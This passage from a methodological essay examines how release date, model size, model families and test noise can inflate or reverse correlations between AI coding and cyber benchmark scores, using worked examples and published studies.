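| 6 | 65 | 50 | +0.9 | −2.8 |
| 7 | 72 | 70 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| 8 | 80 | 72 | −0.9 | −1.9 |

The raw correlation is 0.97 and the Spearman correlation is 1, but the correlation between the residuals is −0.76. In six of the eight rows, the model is above trend on one test and below trend on the other.

Both figures are correct because they describe different parts of the same scores. For these models, the sum of products in the numerator of Pearson's formula is 3,698.5. The two trends contribute 3,735.9 and the residuals contribute −37.4. The residuals are clearly negatively correlated, but they are so small compared with the trends that they barely affect the raw figure.

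The partial correlation formula gives the same answer. Coding scores correlate with date at 0.9971 and cyber scores do at 0.9854, so date alone would produce a correlation of 0.9826 between the two scores. The observed correlation is slightly lower, at 0.9727. The calculation needs more than two decimal places, because at two the coding scores' correlation with date rounds to 1.00 and the formula divides by zero.

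The correlation between the changes in coding and cyber scores from one release to the next is also −0.76. The coding score rises by 12, 6, 12, 5, 10, 7 and 8 points, while the cyber score rises by 3, 12, 5, 20, 5, 20 and 2. Larger coding gains mostly come with smaller cyber gains.

The correlation of −0.76 does not show that getting better at coding makes a model worse at hacking. Developers with limited resources may have worked on the two skills in turn, or coding gains may help cyber scores only one release later. Pairing each coding gain with the cyber gain at the following release gives a correlation of +0.80. That figure is no more reliable than −0.76, because both series alternate between large and small gains, and shifting one of them by one release tends to flip the sign of the correlation. Chance could also explain the pattern because the residuals are small, especially for coding,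 where none exceeds 3 points.

Removing the trend can also raise a correlation. When two series agree much better in their rapid movements than in their slow ones, the raw correlation understates the link between them. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an early textbook, gives the example of infant deaths and deaths at all ages in England and Wales from 1838 to 1904.

### Regressing each score on date

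The simplest method, used for the residuals above, is to fit a trend to each series, subtract it and correlate what is left. It uses every model and can handle unequal gaps between releases and models that share a date. It works well if the trend has the right shape and departures from it are temporary.

If the series are random walks, their departures from a fitted line persist, and subtracting the line can create patterns that weren't there. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that the residuals of a random walk around a fitted line behave as though they followed a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the sample. For ten evenly spaced releases, that is a single swing lasting about eight releases. Two unrelated series will each show such a swing, and the swings may line up or oppose each other by chance. *Pitfalls in the use of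 Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* confirms that pairs of random walks still show spurious correlation after the linear trend is removed.

An even simpler mistake is to subtract a trend of the wrong shape. Five invented models score 40, 56, 68, 76 and 80 on coding and 2, 6, 14, 26 and 42 on cyber. Coding is levelling off, as scores tend to do on a test that has become easy, while cyber is speeding up. Both series are smooth curves without noise, and their raw correlation is 0.89. After subtracting a straight line from each, the correlation is exactly −1. This is only because the curves bend in opposite directions, so coding is above its line in the middle and below it at both ends, and cyber is the other way round. If both had bent the same way, the correlation would have been close to +1, and an analyst might have taken it for strong evidence of a link beyond date.

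Plotting the residuals against date is a good way to catch this. If they form an arch or a bowl, a straight line doesn't fit the data, and adding a date-squared term lets the fitted trend bend. For the eight models above, this term changes the correlation only from −0.76 to −0.72, so curvature doesn't explain the reversal. Each extra term uses up a degree of freedom, though, and with eight models a sufficiently flexible curve would pass through nearly every point and leave almost no residual variation to correlate.

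The shape of a trend also depends on the scale of the scores. Zhu rebuilt the capability scale without six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. The two versions ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998, but spaced them differently. In the analysis that treated capability scores as exact, switching to the rebuilt scale reduced the estimated yearly fall in AI prices at constant capability from about 59% to about 32%. Residuals also depend on spacing, so two cyber scales that agree on which model is best can still disagree about which models are ahead of trend.

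### Comparing changes between releases

The second method is to correlate the gain in coding score at each release with the gain in cyber score. It suits random walks, because subtracting the previous score removes the accumulated steps and leaves only the new one. Granger and Newbold recommended it for series whose neighbouring values are very similar, although they didn't think it would always work. They suggested analysing both the levels and the changes and interpreting the results together.

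Correlating the gains from one model to the next fully removes the shared trend only if releases are evenly spaced, and AI releases are not. Suppose that coding scores rise by 2 points a month and cyber scores by 3, with no other connection. A model released one month after its predecessor gains 2 and 3 points, while one released after six months gains 12 and 18. The gains are then correlated only because the gaps between releases differ in length. Dividing each gain by the number of months removes this trend, but it magnifies random errors when the gap is short. The analyst can instead use partial correlation to control for the length of the gap.

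The result also depends on which model counts as the previous one. If an Anthropic model follows an OpenAI model in the release order, the change in score also reflects differences between the two companies. Comparing each model with its predecessor from the same developer is more meaningful, but it leaves fewer changes to correlate. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models took both the CTF tasks and SWE-Bench Pro. That gives only one change per developer on each test, and a correlation computed from two developers is always 1 or −1 unless their changes are equal on one of the tests.

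Changes in scores are also noisier than the scores themselves. If every score has an independent random error of about 3 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 4.2. When the underlying gains vary by only a few points, this noise can push a real correlation most of the way to zero, so a weak result from this method is poor evidence against a link. Comparing gains at the same release can even give a correlation with the wrong sign if progress in one skill takes a release to reach the other, as in the eight-model example.

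### Comparing models released at about the same time

An analyst can also avoid estimating a trend by grouping the models into short periods, such as one spring. The analyst subtracts the period's average cyber and coding scores from each model's scores, then correlates the differences. The correlation shows whether models that scored higher on coding than others from the same period also tended to score higher on cyber. The trend can have any shape, including jumps between periods, as long as it changes little within a period.

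Subtracting each period's average removes the shared rise only if the periods are short enough for differences between models to outweigh the progress made within them. The eight models above were released too far apart for any grouping to achieve that. If we put them into four pairs of neighbours and subtract each pair's average, the correlation is 0.96, almost the same as the raw figure. The later model in every pair is better on both tests, so each comparison still includes one full release of progress. Subtracting a fitted trend within each period would help, but only with many more models.

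Real samples have more models per month, but many of them are smaller and cheaper versions of the same product. A large model usually scores higher than a smaller version at both coding and hacking. If a group includes both, the correlation will be high because of size, much as the original correlation was high because of date. This is some evidence that the two skills grow together with scale, but it doesn't rule out that they were trained separately, since a large model would also learn more from the same security exercises. Comparing only each developer's largest model would reduce the differences in size, but would leave perhaps three or four models in each period.

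## What adjustment has done to published correlations

Several studies have correlated AI benchmarks across many models, and three have adjusted the results for release date or model size. Their tests mainly cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. None reports an adjusted correlation between a hacking test and a coding test, and the only cyber test any of them names is a set of questions about cyber knowledge. The studies are still relevant to the by-product claim because they give an idea of how much of a typical correlation remains after adjustment and how much that depends on the researchers' choices.

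### Correlations with nothing held constant

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used correlations across models to argue that many AI safety benchmarks really measure general capability. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present gains in capability as gains in safety. The researchers combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They computed its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark.

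TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated with capability at 0.81. Ren and colleagues concluded that it mostly measures capability. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, correlated with capability at −0.31, so a high correlation was not inevitable.

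One of their benchmarks tests cyber knowledge that could help an attacker. They gave higher scores to models that knew less, so the score's correlation of −0.86 with capability means that cyber knowledge itself correlated with capability at 0.86. This somewhat supports the general-ability account, although knowing about hacking is different from breaking into a system.

The correlation between cyber knowledge and training compute was almost identical, at 0.857 after the same change of sign. Among base models, which have not yet had chat training, capability and compute correlated at 0.965. If that value also held for the chat models, the partial correlation between cyber knowledge and capability, with compute held constant, would be about 0.24. If the value were 0.9, the partial correlation would be about 0.40. These figures are rough, partly because Ren and colleagues had compute estimates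 for only 21 of the 26 chat models, but they suggest that most of a correlation of 0.86 could come from large differences in training compute.

Two scores can also correlate highly because they partly measure the same thing. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One correlated with accuracy at 0.20 and the other, the Brier score, at 0.955. The Brier score includes a term that improves as the model gets more answers right, so it partly measures accuracy. CyberBench's bug-fixing tasks overlap with coding tests in the same way.

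Epoch AI correlated pairs of benchmarks from its public database, using about 15 benchmarks and at least five shared models per pair. The median Spearman correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage of Epoch AI's text swaps these last two figures.) A correlation of 0.7 between a cyber test and a coding test would therefore be unremarkable, since benchmarks from different categories typically correlate about as strongly.

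Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Its scores for METR's time-horizon test run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so another benchmark could more easily rank them differently. Published correlations are therefore hard to compare unless their samples cover similar periods.

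One way to check for this is to split the sample by date, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four benchmarks that were too easy and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings. Tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as two tests of the same capability. They repeated the analysis for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and report that their findings held in both groups.

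So the result doesn't come from the older models alone. But each half still contains a trend and a wide range of model sizes. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Desai and colleagues found that how a test is graded can matter more to its correlations than its subject, which is another reason for caution. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, separating those graded by a language model from the rest. Sharing a grading method predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks (a coefficient of 0.53), while sharing a subject did not (−0.06). Cyber and coding tests often share a format, since both tend to give a model a command line and many steps to work with, and some of their correlation may come from that. Desai and colleagues couldn't examine this because all their tasks were single exchanges.

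Results for individual questions can help where overall scores mislead. For pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tried to predict withheld answers by giving each model either one ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. Scores on a bias test called CALM correlated at 0.57 with scores on a reasoning test called EntityMatching, yet separate abilities predicted the answers clearly better. An analyst with task-by-task results could make the same comparison for a cyber test and a coding test.

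### Three adjusted studies

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) all fitted a trend to each test's scores and analysed the residuals.

| Study | Sample | Held constant | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component's share of variation | 90% | 77% |
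| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Parameter count | Mean Spearman correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A component's share and a mean correlation are closely related. If K tests all correlate with each other at about r, the first principal component accounts for a share of about

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

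Five tests with a mean correlation of 0.71 give a share of 77%. Five unrelated tests would still give 20%, so the baseline for these shares is above zero.

Krakauer's five tests were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HumanEval, the only coding test. A straight-line trend over release date accounted for 47% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, with the other tests in between. After Krakauer subtracted these trends, all ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, with a mean of 0.71.

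Krakauer compares the adjusted mean with a raw mean of 0.82, which comes from a different set of eight tests. The 90% share implies a raw mean of about 0.87 for the five tests, so the adjustment lowered the mean by about 0.16, not 0.11.

Even that can understate how much date contributed. The residuals of GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.47, the lowest of the ten pairs. Release date explained 47% of the variance in one test's scores and 72% in the other's, so date alone would produce a correlation of √0.47 × √0.72, or 0.58. Solving the partial correlation formula for the raw correlation gives about 0.76. Date accounts for roughly three quarters of that, although the adjusted correlation is still moderate.

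The residuals of HumanEval, the coding test, still correlated strongly with those of GSM8K (0.90) and MMLU (0.76 to 0.79). Models that scored higher on coding than expected for their time therefore usually did so on school mathematics and general knowledge too. This fits the general-ability account better than one based on a coding-specific skill.

The residuals after adjusting for date probably reflect gaps between stronger and weaker developers, or between larger and smaller training runs, more than fine differences in skills. For example, on Krakauer's general scale, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which came out a few months later, scored 0.

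Krakauer subtracted a straight line from each test's scores, but also found that the best scores over time on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed S-shaped curves. Shared curvature that remains after the subtraction may be keeping the adjusted correlations high.

Krakauer finds a comparison within shorter periods reassuring. Among seven models from April to September 2024, the first component's share was also 77%, and with so little time between releases there should be little trend to remove. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the share was 92%, and Krakauer attributes the later fall to real specialisation by developers. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year, so a shared trend could explain part of the 92%. Seven models are too few to rule that out.

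Kearns had far more models but a narrower set of tests. The 19 subtasks all come from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and none tests hacking. They include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against parameter count and ranked the models by their residuals.

Parameter count accounted for 12% of the variation in scores on the worst-fitting subtask and 52% on the best. Even for two subtasks at 52%, size alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.52, so something else must contribute to the raw mean correlation of 0.64. Training data and methods are obvious candidates, as is release date, which Kearns didn't adjust for. The shared multiple-choice format may also contribute. Parameter count is also a cruder control than compute, because a developer can train a small model on far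 more text than a larger one.

Kearns's further analysis shows how easily one can credit the wrong adjustment. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. A model that included parameter count and also stretched the score scale near both ends produced two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. Kearns presents this as the removal of a factor that had stood in for size, but a version with the stretched scale and no parameter count gave 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to account for nearly all of the difference.

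### How the choice of unit changed Zhu's verdict

Zhu, who also built the capability scale from 64 benchmarks, used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The 12 tests include two versions of Terminal-Bench and the scientific programming test SciCode, but no dedicated cyber test. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but sets aside variation specific to a single test. Zhu extracted three factors and measured the first factor's share of the variation that the three explained together.

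Before collecting the data, Zhu predicted that adjusting for date would lower this share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu recorded the prediction as failed.

I'd be wrong to make much of a tenth of a point, and so would anyone else.

The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a fall of more than twice the threshold. Zhu based the threshold on the mistaken belief that Kearns had reported a dominant factor's share falling from 72% to 41% after an adjustment for size. Zhu later corrected the reading but kept the threshold.

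Whether the prediction passed also depended on what counted as one model. In the main analysis, each reasoning setting of a model was a separate row, so one product could appear several times. Zhu had originally planned to use one row per underlying model. That version has 89 rows instead of 96, and the share falls from 90.2% to 66.1%. The drop of 24.1 points is well above the threshold, so the prediction passes, although it fails in the main analysis.

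A likely reason is that several settings of one model share a release date but have different scores. These score differences add variation that date can't explain, which makes date look less important. Extra reasoning probably also helps more on some tests than on others, which would weaken the first factor. The same could happen in a cyber and coding sample that lists one model at low, medium and high effort.

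Zhu also adjusted for training compute in the 58 rows where it was known. Adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variation they have in common. That doesn't seem to explain the smaller drop, because a regression on both removes at least as much variation from every score as a regression on date alone. The share is a ratio, so it can rise when the total variation shrinks. The smaller drop is therefore poor evidence that compute adds little.

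When Zhu used ranks instead of raw scores, the unadjusted share rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, a bigger change than the date adjustment made.

### Predicting a test from the others

Zhu's second analysis avoids some of these difficulties because it measures how well scores on some tests predict scores on another. Zhu left out one test and predicted each model's score on it from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu fitted the predictor on four fifths of the rows and predicted the remaining fifth, in rotation, re-estimating the factors each time so that no information leaked from the held-out rows.

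Zhu focused mainly on four tests of economically useful work, such as professional tasks, banking workflows and command-line jobs. Release timing and model size predicted 46% of the variation in scores on these tests, the plain average of the other tests predicted 77%, and the three factors predicted 81%. The improvement from 77% to 81% is small but unlikely to be chance. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and the improvement was almost the same with one row per model.

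The result held for two linear prediction methods but reversed for two based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. The three factors also helped to predict the eight other tests, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic work.

For the by-product claim, the 77% is probably the more important number. If hacking tests behave like these four, a plain average of many benchmarks would predict most of the variation in cyber scores, and a coding score would have to improve on that prediction to be evidence of a separate link between coding and cyber ability. An analyst who adapts the method should leave out every cyber test at once. Zhu left out one test at a time, so Terminal-Bench Hard could help predict Terminal-Bench 2.1, and one CTF benchmark could likewise help predict another.

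### The dispute over what date adjustment removes

Krakauer calls the part of the general factor that disappears after adjustment "temporal inflation", which implies that the smaller figure is the true one. Zhu disagrees, because later models have newer data, algorithms and training methods, so the part that follows date contains real progress. Kearns's thesis takes a similar view of model size, treating it as a cause of capability.

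Zhu's reading seems right for the by-product claim, because the claim is that general progress is the cause. But without the adjustment, a by-product looks the same as separate coding and security training that improve at the same time.

The adjustment separates these two possibilities less well in samples where date accounts for more of the variation in general ability. Suppose that each score equals general ability plus independent noise with a tenth of the variance of general ability. The raw correlation is then 0.91. If date accounts for half of the variation in general ability, which is about what Zhu found for the first factor, the correlation between residuals is 0.83. If date accounts for 95%, it is 0.33, although the link between the skills is the same. If the two scores had nothing in common except date, the adjusted correlation would be zero in both samples.

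Date adjustment is therefore informative when the sample contains strong and weak models from the same months, but much less so when it contains only leading models. In a sample like the UK AI Security Institute's ten CTF models, whose scores closely followed release date, an adjusted correlation of 0.3 could be what we would expect if the by-product claim were true, and a few points of noise could hide that correlation.

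A high correlation after adjusting for release date wouldn't show that cyber skill is a by-product of coding skill. A developer with more money and staff than its rivals can afford better data for both coding and security, and its models would then score above the trend for their release dates on both tests. Statistics on scores can't distinguish these two explanations, but information about what the developer trained for can.

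### Choosing what to hold constant

Much of the disagreement goes away once the analyst says what the correlation is for.

| Question | Hold constant | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Can a coding score forecast a cyber score? | Nothing | A forecast from release date alone |
| Are generally abler models better at hacking than others of their time? | Release date | The same adjustment applied to unrelated tests |
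| Do better data and methods raise both skills, apart from scale? | Release date and training compute | The figure adjusted for date alone |
| Does coding help hacking more than other skills do? | A general factor built without cyber or coding tests | The same calculation with mathematics in place of coding |

Someone who only wants to know whether a new model needs a cyber evaluation has no reason to remove the trend, because it helps the forecast for as long as it lasts. For this purpose, the coding score is useful if it improves on a simpler forecast. Kearns reports an encouraging result from using the lowest 80% of scores on a subtask to predict the highest 20%. Parameter count alone gave an average squared error of 3.56, while two ways of estimating ability from the other subtasks gave 1.47 and 1.16. The difference between the last two could be chance.

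For the question about general ability, a broad index is a better choice than a coding score, but it should exclude the cyber test. Holding compute constant would be a mistake here, because larger training runs are one of the main ways developers raise general ability. Compute belongs in the analysis only when the question is whether something other than scale connects the skills. Even then, compute data may be unavailable, as they were for 38 of Zhu's 96 rows.

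The specific coding link is the hardest to test. The general factor has to exclude both the coding and cyber tests, because including them biases the correlation between their residuals, the parts of the scores that the factor leaves unexplained. If the general score is just the average of coding and cyber, a model that is 5 points above that average on coding must be 5 points below it on cyber, so the residuals correlate at exactly −1. With K equally weighted tests, the residuals have an average correlation of about −1/(K − 1).

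Krakauer's second analysis has this problem. After removing the first component of the five tests from those same tests, Krakauer found a mean correlation of −0.24 and inferred that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone gives −0.25 for five tests, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. Differences between individual pairs may still be informative. For example, HumanEval's residuals correlated at 0.53 with GSM8K's and −0.68 with GPQA Diamond's. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for future work, and it would need the same care.

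Leaving both tests out of the index creates a different problem, because no index measures general ability perfectly. Suppose that coding, cyber and the index each correlate with general ability at 0.95 and have no other connection. The partial correlation between coding and cyber, with the index held constant, is then 0.47. All of it comes from general ability that the index failed to capture, not from a specific link between coding and cyber. With an index that correlated with general ability at 0.99, it would fall to 0.16. The comparison with mathematics is therefore necessary, because if mathematics scores also have a partial correlation of 0.47 with cyber scores, coding has no special role.

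The kinds of test in the index also matter. Ren and colleagues' capability score rightly excludes coding and cyber tests, but it consists of question-and-answer tests. An index like that would miss the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. Hacking and software engineering both require that ability, so the analyst might mistake its effect for a specific link between coding and cyber scores. Zhu's data are tentative evidence of this risk. In the three-factor version of Zhu's analysis, after adjustment for date, both Terminal-Bench tests grouped with professional tasks and banking workflows, while SciCode grouped with graduate-level science questions. Zhu treats the grouping as exploratory because the planned rule supported only one factor. Still, it would be sensible to include long tasks that involve neither programming nor security, such as Zhu's banking test.

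## What can be inferred from a handful of models

Even the right adjustment is of little use if the sample is too small. Only four models took both the CTF tasks and SWE-Bench Pro in the UK AI Security Institute's study, and a typical comparison of cyber and coding scores includes about ten. With so few models, chance alone can move the measured correlation far from its true value. The usual formulas also understate the uncertainty because they assume the models are independent of one another.

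### How wide the uncertainty is

The standard way to put an interval around a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

*Assessing time series correlation significance* explains that for n independent pairs of unrelated values, z is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). The spread is nearly the same when the true correlation isn't zero, so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), which the analyst converts back to r.

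An observed correlation of 0.9 gives z = 1.47. With ten models the standard deviation is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21 and the interval for r from 0.62 to 0.98.

| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.9 | Chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 27% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 80% |

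In the earlier example, release date alone produced a correlation of 0.81. That value lies inside all three intervals, so even an observed correlation of 0.9 across 30 models wouldn't rule out release date as the explanation for the entire correlation.

Holding a variable constant increases the standard deviation of z as much as removing one model would, because the standard deviation is 1/√(n − k − 3) with k variables held constant. In the same example, an observed correlation of 0.85 fell to a partial correlation of 0.21 once date was held constant. With eight models, the interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.65 to 0.83. An observed correlation of 0.95 gave a partial correlation of 0.74, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.96, so eight models are too few to distinguish no link beyond date from an almost perfect one.

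The last column of the table shows statistical power, the chance that a test at the 5% level detects a link that really exists. For 80% power, the number of models needed is about

n = 3 + k + (2.8/z)²

where z is Fisher's value for the true partial correlation. With date held constant, that means about 30 independent models for a partial correlation of 0.5, 11 for 0.8 and 86 for 0.3.

Low power also distorts the results that reach statistical significance. With ten models, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant. If the true value is 0.5, every significant positive estimate will be too high, and anyone who reads only the significant results will overestimate the link.

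Even less can be inferred from very small subsamples. Krakauer split the models into four periods and found that the general factor weakened over time. The last period, from September 2024 onwards, has four models. Their scores on four tests had a mean correlation of 0.43, and the first component accounted for 64% of the variation. The mean correlation for eight models from 2023 and early 2024 was 0.90.

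If two tests are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, their correlation across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it would be 0.43 or higher more than a quarter of the time. The first component's 64% is no more informative. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real link between four tests, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the shuffling test can't be applied to four models and four tests and calls the last period's result descriptive, but the paper's abstract still reports the fall to 64%.

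### Models that share data, code and mistakes

These calculations treat each model as an independent draw from a large population of possible models, but real models are related. Successive models from one developer share data, code and staff, and rival developers train on overlapping internet text and read the same research.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike two models are by counting how often they picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The count excludes questions that either model got right, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right.

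| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also strongly correlated. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models with the same base architecture.

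Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered more than the company did. The researchers estimated from a regression that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. Sharing a company added only 2 points. This is a problem for cyber comparisons, which mostly use the strongest models. An analyst also can't identify all the related models from company names. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

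Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Unrelated models will tend to pick the same tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is mistaken, they can be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The figures therefore don't directly give a number of independent models, and nobody has done the same analysis for CTF tasks.

How alike two models look also depends on the score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five variants of one small model and compared their answers on a long general-knowledge test and a much shorter mathematics test. Across all questions, the variants' answers correlated at about 0.9. The chance errors in their average scores correlated at only 0.46, because the mathematics test contributed 91% of the noise in the average and the variants differed more on it. When they treated whole school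 subjects, rather than single questions, as the unit of chance, the correlation between these errors rose to 0.92.

### The effective number of models

A formula gives the amount of information lost when neighbouring values in a series resemble each other. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) shows why it is needed. The paper correlates activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. About 5% of these pairs should have passed a test at the 5% level by chance, but 35% did. With the paper's correction for the resemblance, 2.6% passed.

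The simplest correction, which the statistician Bartlett proposed in 1935, replaces n with

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

where a is the correlation of the coding series with its own previous value and b is the same for the cyber series. If both are 0.7, ab is 0.49 and ten models count as about 3.4. Putting 3.4 into Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.91 to 1.00 around an observed 0.9, which is hardly any information at all. If only one series has this kind of memory, ab is zero and all ten models count.

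Bartlett's formula suits series that fluctuate around a stable level, so the analyst should remove the trend first. It also assumes that each value depends directly only on the one before and that the two series have no true connection. The formula is therefore useful for testing whether a link exists but poor for measuring a strong one, so the interval above is only a rough guide. Ten models are also too few to estimate a to better than about ±0.2, and the effective number depends heavily on a and b, falling from 6 when both are 0.5 to 1 when both are 0.9.

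The residuals of the eight invented models correlated at −0.76, which is just significant at the 5% level if the models are treated as independent. But both sets of residuals tend to alternate between high and low, with a = −0.55 and b = −0.43. Because ab is positive, the eight models count as only about 4.9 independent ones. The interval for the correlation then runs from almost −1 to 0.78, so chance is enough to explain the reversed sign.

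A sample from several developers isn't really a single series, so a version for families is often more sensible. If n models come in families of m, and a and b are now the correlations between members of one family on each test, the effective number is roughly

n/[1 + (m − 1)ab]

Twelve models from three developers, with both correlations at 0.8, count as 4.1 independent models. Two models from each of six developers would count as 7.3, so adding developers is better than adding models from developers already in the sample.

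Krakauer's full collection has 39 models, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made 34 of them. In the extreme case where each developer's models are interchangeable, the 39 would count as fewer than five independent models.

### Noise from short tests

Each score also depends partly on chance. If a model solves a share p of the n tasks on a test, the standard error of its score is √[p(1 − p)/n]. A score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points on the 40 tasks of Cybench and 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

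The standard error of 7.9 points somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because all the models face the same 40 tasks. If these happen to be unusually hard, every score drops and the differences between models change less. Running each task five times cuts the standard error to 3.5 points if a model has an even chance on every task, but more runs don't help if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. In that case, only adding tasks would reduce the error.

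Noise hardly affects a raw correlation but can ruin a detrended one. The important quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = true variance/(true variance + noise variance)

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose cyber scores have a true standard deviation of 25 points across the whole sample, plus noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their reliability, the true variance divided by the total variance, is 625/689, or 0.91. A true correlation of 1 with a noiseless coding score would then appear as 0.95.

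Removing the trend might leave true residuals with a standard deviation of only 5 points, while that of the noise is still 8. Reliability then falls to 25/89, or 0.28, and the same perfect correlation appears as 0.53, or as 0.28 if the coding residuals are just as noisy. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.53 takes about 27 independent models, and detecting one of 0.28 takes about 100. A weak correlation after detrending is therefore poor evidence that cyber and coding skill are unrelated.

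Spearman's correction estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. It is risky in small samples because it magnifies errors in the reliabilities. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

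Estimating reliability also requires repeating every step of the measurement, according to *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues*, a biology paper that uses Spearman's correction. For AI tests, that would mean running the whole evaluation again, not just rescoring the same answers, and ideally using different tasks of the same kind.

Noise can weaken a correlation, but as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out, it can also inflate one. This happens when the errors in the two scores go in the same direction, for example if a hosting company runs a model at the wrong reasoning level on both tests.

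### Plotting the models and leaving some out

An analyst with a small sample can still check how fragile the result is. Here are nine invented models, all from the same month so that there is no time trend to remove. The scores are points above or below the average of the nine.

| Developer | Coding scores of its three models | Cyber scores of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +6, +7 | +7, +4, +7 |
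| B | −4, −3, −2 | −2, −5, −2 |
| C | −4, −3, −2 | −4, −1, −4 |

The correlation is 0.93, and Fisher's interval for nine independent models is 0.70 to 0.99.

The first check is to plot the scores, with a different colour for each developer. In this plot, three models cluster at the top right and six at the bottom left, and the two scores are unrelated among models from the same developer. A plot is the quickest way to spot this pattern or a single extreme model, but with three developers nobody can tell by eye whether the gap between the clusters is due to chance.

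The next step is to leave out each model in turn and recompute the correlation, including any trend adjustment. For the nine models it stays between 0.90 and 0.94. For OpenAI's three models, the correlation of 0.99 between Terminal-Bench and the CTF challenges becomes −1 without GPT‑5.3‑Codex. When the UK AI Security Institute left single models out of its cyber time-horizon trend, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

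Krakauer gives great weight to a change in the mix of tests that defines the general factor. The factor rotated by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. In Krakauer's leave-one-out check, removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the factor by 5.6 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees for a typical model. Much of the supposed change in what general ability means for AI therefore depends on one model.

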